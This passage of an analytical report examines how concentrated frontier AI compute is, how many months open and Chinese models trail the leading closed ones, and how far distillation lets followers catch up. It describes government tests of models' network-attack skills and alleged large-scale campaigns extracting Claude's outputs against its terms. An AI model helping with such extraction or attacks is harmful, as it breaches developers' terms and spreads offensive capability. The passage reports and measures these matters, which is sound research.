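The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 51%. Their share was therefore probably under half, but this is not certain.

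Google's and Meta's shares are also smaller than one would expect from their wealth. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that went to its cloud business, and some of the rest went to other uses, such as recommending videos. Meta uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

The leaders' share has probably grown since. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Forecasts of the power available to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that both will roughly quadruple their compute again in 2026. If the world's total triples again, the two companies' share will rise from about 18% to 24% that year. In a longer illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, two companies that start with 20% and keep growing a third faster than everyone else have 40% after two and a half years and about 80%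 after five.

Anthropic's filings for its sale of shares show that it is buying compute far in advance. On 2 November 2026 it disclosed purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $121.3 billion will go to Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

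Only about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and roughly half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Of the total, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total leaves out another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

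The figure for the next twelve months is the most useful for judging who could keep up. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so these commitments alone slightly exceed its current revenue. It can pay because its sales are growing fast and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A competitor without such reserves would have to find lenders.

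### From high cost to few builders

A high price keeps people out only if they can't raise the money and can't manage with less compute, and either condition can be false even when the price is high.

Cottier and colleagues addressed the first condition in a summary of their study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). They expected developers to struggle to raise capital unless investors came to believe that the returns would justify the costs. Investors have since shown considerable confidence in those returns. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Lenders have since put up nearly that sum, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

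A company created for the purpose, rather than Anthropic, borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can have the chips sold if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, has agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Google gives similar support for the data centres.

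The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee. It carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Part of that gap exists because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last, so Broadcom's guarantee lowers the rate by less than 2.75 percentage points. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading companies' compute.

This is good evidence that capital was not scarce for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because Anthropic already had one of the best models and a fast-growing business, and most of its lenders still wanted a richer company to back the debt. A start-up with no customers would have to persuade a company like Broadcom or Google to back it. Few companies can get such backing, but suppliers and lenders decide how many do, and they profit from having more customers. Google, for example, guarantees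 the rent on Anthropic's data centres even though Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic.

Competing also takes far more money now than it did a few years ago. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and a company spending that much today would have about 1% of Anthropic's present budget. The total supply of money is also limited. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If lenders became nervous, they would probably turn away newcomers before they turned away OpenAI.

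The main reason to doubt that the five richest developers can keep others out is the compute they do not use. On the three-month assumption, this compute came to almost 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than five times what OpenAI used. An entrant could in principle match SpaceXAI, in fifth place, by renting 6% of it. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used for DeepSeek's training run, that would cost about $11 billion a year. Universities and ordinary start-ups couldn't pay this, but large technology companies, rich governments and start-ups with backing like Anthropic's could.

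The reserve is smaller than it looks, because most of these chips are already being used to run open models, generate video, recommend products or serve second-rank developers. An entrant would have to outbid their current users. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Even Anthropic paid well above its long-term prices for compute at short notice. It spent $5 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter and gave this as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million.

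The leaders are also renting this reserve of computing power themselves. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, then rented all of it and part of a second site to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Both companies are among the five richest developers. The deal shows that a company with enough money can get a very large cluster quickly, but also that the richest developers are likely to outbid others for one.

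Developers that want to rent compute have few companies to rent from. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. So far they have been willing to rent to their competitors. If they stopped, or if a government told them to stop, they could shut out a new developer that could afford to rent. The number of builders could then stay small even if chips became cheap, because access would depend more on permission than on cost.

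New supply helps entrants. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025. Anthropic and Google had already claimed many of them, but production on this scale makes it hard for any two companies to buy the whole supply.

The evidence supports a limited version of the argument. Competing with OpenAI or Anthropic in every area costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and few organisations can raise that much. That group can change, and who is in it depends as much on lenders, suppliers and landlords as on the price of training a model.

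The other condition, that nobody can reach the leading edge with less compute, is harder to defend. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, yet Chinese companies have built most of the strongest open models. They may be doing this by learning from the leaders' outputs, in which case they still need somebody else to pay for the leading model first. But they may not need the leaders if they have found much cheaper ways to train.

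## How far behind the leading models the followers are

How much the Chinese companies have achieved with so little money depends on how close their models come to the best ones. Both sides of the dispute express this gap in months, and estimates published since late 2025 range from three to ten. Much of the variation comes from different choices about how to measure the gap.

### Measuring a lag

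The lag can be measured as the time between the date a closed model first reached a given score on a test and the date an open model first did. OpenAI released o1-preview, the trial version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it set new highs on several tests. DeepSeek-R1 reached some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. Repeating this calculation on many tests, say at every five percentage points, gives a large set of lags to average.

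Those 4.3 months can be measured from either end. Measured forward from September 2024, they are the time open models took to match a new closed model. Measured backward from January 2025, they are the age of the closed model that the best open model had just matched. A developer that wants to know how long its new model will stay ahead needs the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it for today's leaders because the open models that will match them do not exist yet. Averaging only the recent leads that have already ended would underestimate how long leads last, because the longer ones are still running. The usual figures are therefore backward-looking.

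How far followers trailed in the past is a poor guide to how far they will trail after the leaders have made an unusually large advance. In July 2026 the UK's AISI found that the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. But in April two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever seen. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the measured lag cannot predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

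The lag also depends on the measurement date. It is shortest when a new open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Suppose a new open model appears every four months and matches the best closed model from three months earlier. The lag is three months on release day, which is the figure the company launching the model will naturally quote, but it grows to almost seven months just before the next release and averages five.

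### The main estimates

Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-5 scores 150, and the best models of October 2026 scored 169. Other estimates come from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (2026), and a group of researchers who compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report Epoch AI's newest figure for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*.

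| Estimate | Followers | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models since January 2023 | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data to the end of 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Open models | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Open models | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
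| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

All of these averages are shorter than the year that the critics of *AI 2027* took from Epoch AI in 2025.

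Epoch AI's estimates of three months and four months are too close together to show that the lag grew. The first is 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It also averages over periods with very different lags. The lag disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. It returned in September with OpenAI's o1-mini.

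The four-month figure depends heavily on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because ECI scores are uncertain, the researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. They counted an open model as having caught up with any earlier leader it beat in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous because a model can pass it while probably being worse. When they required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

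Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule matters. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. But K2.6's uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps with those of nearly every closed model released that winter, so under the generous rule it can count as level with models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

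Chinese models trail by an average of seven months and open models by three, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open. Part of the difference comes from Llama, which is American and so counts only toward the open-model average. Another part comes from Epoch AI calculating the two averages differently. No Chinese model matched GPT-4, from March 2023, until May 2024, which accounts for the maximum lag of 14 months. The first open model to match GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2, was also Chinese, so open models took just as long. But Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for open models averaged over levels of the index, and this lag affected only a narrow band of scores. Its Chinese comparison averaged over days, so the long lag raised the average more.

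By 2026, Chinese models and open models in general trailed the leading models by about the same amount. When the researchers who used 17 benchmarks repeated their analysis with only Chinese open models, the lags were almost the same back to July 2024 and longer before then.

Epoch AI has measured two other lags. According to its *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The other lag, which is more relevant to someone without access to a data centre, is the time until a frontier capability reaches models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip. As of August 2025, it was a year or less.

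### Why private tests give longer lags

Open models were twice as far behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, as on public ones. This is probably because makers of open models train towards the public tests. They may fail to remove test questions from the training data, or keep adjusting the model until its public scores go up. Closed developers can do this too, but they depend less on benchmark scores to attract users.

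CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest evidence for this explanation. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the choice of tests changed the measured lag by six months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

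| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard security puzzles from a teaching site) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
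| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because CAISI built the security test from puzzles on a teaching site, and V4 did as badly on it as on the secret tests. The last three tests are all hard, but on the mathematics test all three models score too close to 100% for the results to tell them apart. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake.

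Poor hosting could also make the lag on private tests look longer. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and use another company that runs the open model and promises not to store data. Such companies sometimes run a model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores. Such hosting problems cannot easily explain V4's results, because CAISI ran the model itself on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. A fault could still affect only long tasks, but training towards the tests and the difficulty of the questions seem more likely explanations.

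The measured lag also depends on which models are tested. If nobody runs a strong open model on a benchmark, the measured lag keeps growing until someone tests a later open model. In the 17-benchmark comparison, one lag of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2 ended with Kimi K2.5, probably because few other open models had official results. Epoch AI noted in October 2025 that it lacked enough scores for two recent open models, so the lag probably looked longer then than it was. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

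Leaks can favour closed models too. OpenAI had access to many of the questions in FrontierMath, which counts as a private test, and the makers of closed models could in principle have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers submitted them to the models. Either leak would help closed models reach high scores sooner, which would lengthen the lag on private tests. The true difference in lag between public and private tests may therefore be smaller than the factor of two.

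Practical work is harder to measure than either kind of test. The 17-benchmark comparison speculates that open models are even further behind there, because large closed developers have more paying customers and more varied data to learn from. In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, and the results offer some support for this view. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart report that open models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues are more favourable to open models. They think nobody used R1 for work of economic value, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

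The private tests deserve more weight than the public ones, but their estimate of eight to ten months is probably too long for general capability. Hosting problems, the absence of some open models, and lucky scores by closed models all inflate it. CAISI's estimate of eight months avoids the hosting problem but covers only one model. Epoch AI's estimate of six months under the stricter rule comes mostly from public tests and is probably too short.

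### Security skills

Estimates for hacking are among the most careful, because two governments pay for them. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The second was a set of simulated company networks, including the one that K3 later attacked. On these, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders.

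Followers were therefore further behind at sustaining a long attack than at the individual skills it requires. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks and could not tell whether a model stopped for lack of hacking skill or for lack of long-term planning. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag of these models may be slightly shorter. CAISI reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2, which it rated as probably the best open model for hacking at its release but still well below the strongest American models.

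GLM-5.3 followed within months, scoring 160 on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview reached 162 and 165 in April. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measures the lag from those releases to October. But GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Measuring to that date instead gives a lag of four to five and a half months. The figures from AISI and Epoch AI are therefore closer than they look, and they do not show that followers fell further behind between July and October.

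GLM-5.3 has also led to a shorter estimate of the lag. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. In late September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the maker of GLM, but their finding is consistent with Epoch AI's scores. GLM-5.3 has the same type of skill as Mythos Preview but is five points worse at it, so the length of the lead depends on whether a follower must match Mythos Preview's level or only have the same type of skill.

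AISI found that the security lag narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the lag in general capabilities was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a narrowing over two years to 4–8 months. The last two findings are compatible if the lag fell steeply from 14 months in early 2024 and then rose part of the way back. Security seems to be an exception to this later growth, which looks larger when measured from R1 because the lag was unusually small then.

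### Models that companies keep to themselves

An index can include a model only after someone outside the company has tested it or the company has published its scores. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the lag may be too short because leading companies do not always release their best models. In its data, Epoch lists one example, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without an ECI score.

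Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and its release to 16 April 2025. Measuring a follower's lag from the release therefore leaves out nearly four months, plus however long OpenAI had the model before announcing it. The released version may have differed from the announced one, so four months is only a rough guide.

Followers hold their models back too. If a leader holds a model for four months before release and a follower holds its own for one, a measured lag of six months corresponds to a true lag of nine. If both wait three months, the measured lag is correct. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 only 11 days after announcing the model, but outsiders do not know how long it had been using K3 before the announcement.

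Leading companies have more reason to delay releasing a new model, since they worry about misuse and can use the model in their own research. The error is therefore probably in the direction Epoch AI suggests, but its size is unknown and varies over time. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations but let AISI test it, so the model appears in the security comparisons long before most people could use it.

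### From months to capability

One way to convert a lag in months into a gap in capability is to compare the length of tasks that models can finish about half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Task length has no upper limit. If it doubles every *D* months among the leaders, a follower *L* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/*D*) times as long as the leaders can.

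| Lag | Follower's task length if leaders double every 4 months | If leaders double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the leader's | 74% |
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 10 months | 18% | 37% |

Epoch AI estimates that open models are four months behind the leading models, while CAISI estimates eight. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, open models can do tasks half as long as the leading models can by Epoch AI's estimate, and a quarter as long by CAISI's. The same lag means a larger gap in capability when AI advances faster.

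The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. Suppose the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, and open models stay exactly four months behind the best closed model. When the closed model can do 16-hour tasks, open models can do 8-hour tasks, so the gap is eight hours. A year later, the closed model can do 128-hour tasks and open models can do 64-hour tasks. The lag is still four months and the ratio is still one half, but the gap has grown eightfold, to 64 hours. On a measure capped at 100%, the gap in percentage points instead shrinks to almost nothing as both models approach the cap, even if the lag never changes. People who want to show that followers are catching up or falling behind can therefore do so by choosing the scale.

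CAISI's method gives another conversion, based on how likely a model is to solve a given task. It uses a technique from school examinations, in which each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The better model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are therefore higher by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds.

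GPT-5.5 scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out within days of it, scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 12. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Where V4 succeeds one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed nearly six times in ten. But where V4 already succeeds 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can add less than three percentage points. An eight-month lag will therefore be obvious to people whose tasks are at the limit of what models can do, but hardly noticeable to those who use AI only for easy tasks.

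The simulated attacks show both a quick catch-up and a growing gap. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. K3 completed it about three months later in one of ten attempts, so the lag is about three months if one success is enough. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and by that standard K3 had not caught up. The closed models then moved on to Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

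### A lead of months

These measurements refute the lead claim if it means that followers need years to match a leading model. The longest lag Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023 was 14 months, and no lag measured in 2026 comes near that. For most of this year, the best open model was probably about six months behind the best closed model that outsiders could test. The estimate could reasonably be four months under a generous definition of catching up, or eight months on hard or private tests. Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is lower than any of these, and the one for Amazon Ergo is close to six months.

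The measurements also show that the leaders do have a lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and in October 2026 closed models still held the top places. Followers have repeatedly matched earlier leading models, but they have hardly ever matched the current one, apart from Llama for a few weeks in 2024. These figures describe only the best follower at each moment, so a typical follower is further behind.

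The lead claim therefore holds for purposes that need a few months and fails for those that need a few years. For purposes in between, the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Bostrom's six-month safety pause would erase the leader's lead on Epoch AI's generous estimate but leave it two months ahead on CAISI's. If the leader had also kept its model secret for longer than its rivals kept theirs, it would have more time than either estimate suggests.

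## How far copying and distillation make up for less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models, which have stayed within months of the leading ones. If a tenth of the compute is enough to keep up, high costs will not keep the number of builders small. But if the followers keep up only by copying, far fewer companies could lead than the number of good models suggests.

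Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis considers three ways developers can get more from limited compute: inventing better methods, reproducing other developers' methods, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Each closes the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If a method doubles everyone's efficiency, a developer with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage.

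### Inventing better methods

Chinese developers have invented many techniques of their own. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a congressional committee several examples. DeepSeek found a way for a model to relate each part of a text to the rest with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot AI designed a model that handles texts of up to a million tokens with far less memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model stores its weights as 4-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run.

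A shortage of compute may encourage developers to try risky designs, because they lose less when a small training run fails. A leader whose runs are many times larger has good reason to repeat what worked last time.

Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that if anyone has an advantage in inventing new methods, it is the richer companies. Researchers need compute to check whether an idea still works in a large model. Some of the best ideas, including the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), also save a larger share of compute in larger models. Leading companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the most notable advances, such as reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

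That record does not prove that the advances needed much compute, since the richest companies also employed many of the best researchers. The more serious problem for followers is that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI give their inventions away by publishing technical papers along with their models' weights. If one of them finds a way to halve the cost of training, a company with ten times the compute can use the same method and keep its tenfold advantage.

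### Reproducing other developers' methods

Copying a method looks more promising, because the leader has already run the failed experiments. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that a valuable research secret may fit in a single sentence, so departing researchers can take it with them. Even an announcement without details helps, because other developers learn from it that an approach works.

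Yet copying takes time and often falls short. A follower that fully understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. An academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2 scored about 80% on a test where the original scored about 90%, though it may have used only half as much compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, and they would not need to if they could copy complete training methods.

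Rich developers also copy, perhaps faster than poorer ones. Epoch AI heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the announcement, although it may have had the method working sooner.

Followers may be able to buy training data for much less than leading developers pay if they wait. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports what people in the industry said in Beijing in early 2026. In their example, a leading developer pays about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples, and the seller can't offer it to anyone else for one or two months. Chinese companies then buy part of the same data for $1–2 million. Some companies also reportedly wait for DeepSeek to publish its next model and build on it. On this account, a follower is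 months behind because it has to wait for the data and then train.

These stories are unverified, and followers clearly do substantial work of their own. AI Proem itself notes that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion further tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But if the stories are even partly true, some Chinese companies depend on DeepSeek as well as on American companies, and fewer companies are building AI independently than the total number of companies suggests.

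### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. The developer gives the prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and stores its answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then throws out bad answers, such as code that fails when run.

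Next, the developer trains the weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, adjusting its weights at each step to make the teacher's next token more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to work through new problems much as the teacher does. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student tries problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

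In the distillation method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible output. If the teacher gives one next word a 70% probability and another 20%, the student learns both figures, whereas a student trained on the teacher's text gets only the chosen word. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the full probabilities, so outsiders learn less from each answer. Many companies also hide the model's reasoning.

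*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that developers also use stronger models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Leading companies distil their own models too. Google, for instance, makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and a company can use models it has not released as teachers. Followers have the advantage that another company paid to train the teacher and supplies the chips that generate its answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, describes this use of another company's chips as a way to get more compute for companies that have money but cannot buy enough chips.

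### How much compute distillation saves

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
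| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1, but it uses almost as many parameters for each token, so it is weak evidence that distillation saves compute. The 7-billion-parameter student is more informative because it uses only about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1. It kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of its scores on AIME and GPQA. On GPQA, the smallest student scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

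Epoch AI also estimated that, without distillation, the student models would have needed several times more pre-training to get the same scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. This difference suggests that distillation can save far more pre-training on a narrow skill than on general ability.

Two other cases involve broader tests. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only 56% of direct comparisons, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

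Epoch AI tentatively concludes from these cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. One case gives the saving in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can do what would otherwise take 40% of the leader's compute. It still has to make up the rest another way, accept a weaker model or wait for training to get cheaper.

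R1 is a weak counterexample. It matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but there are doubts about that estimate, and R1 came out later, when better methods had reduced the compute everyone needed for training.

### The accusations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distilling their models in violation of their terms of service. The most detailed accusations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which covers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in a June letter of the largest such campaign it knew of. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at at least 44.8 million exchanges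 with Claude.

The table converts exchanges into tokens using Interconnects' assumption that each exchange contained 10,000–25,000.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, roughly | Skills it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
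| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

In Interconnects' view, DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much, but MiniMax and Moonshot AI collected enough to improve their models' post-training noticeably. For comparison, Olmo 3's post-training used about 20 billion tokens. Volume is a crude measure, though. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers make a student model worse, and a developer that uses Claude to clean its data may go through many tokens to get a few good ones.

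Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it competes with all four companies and supports export controls on advanced chips. In its February post, it argues that Chinese progress does not show that the controls are failing, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic's counts may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them. SCSP, which also wants to protect America's lead, calls them allegations.

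The American government has made the strongest claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The claim calls for some caution, because the government is also trying to restrict China's access to chips and the advisory contains at least one serious mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models used to train R1 and V3, but they came out months after R1 and V3 and could have helped to train only later versions.

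China's commerce ministry has the opposite interest. It called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that distillation is common. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling. But Thinking Machines had permission because K2.5 is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

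Journalists have supplied evidence that does not depend on either government. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and official documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training.

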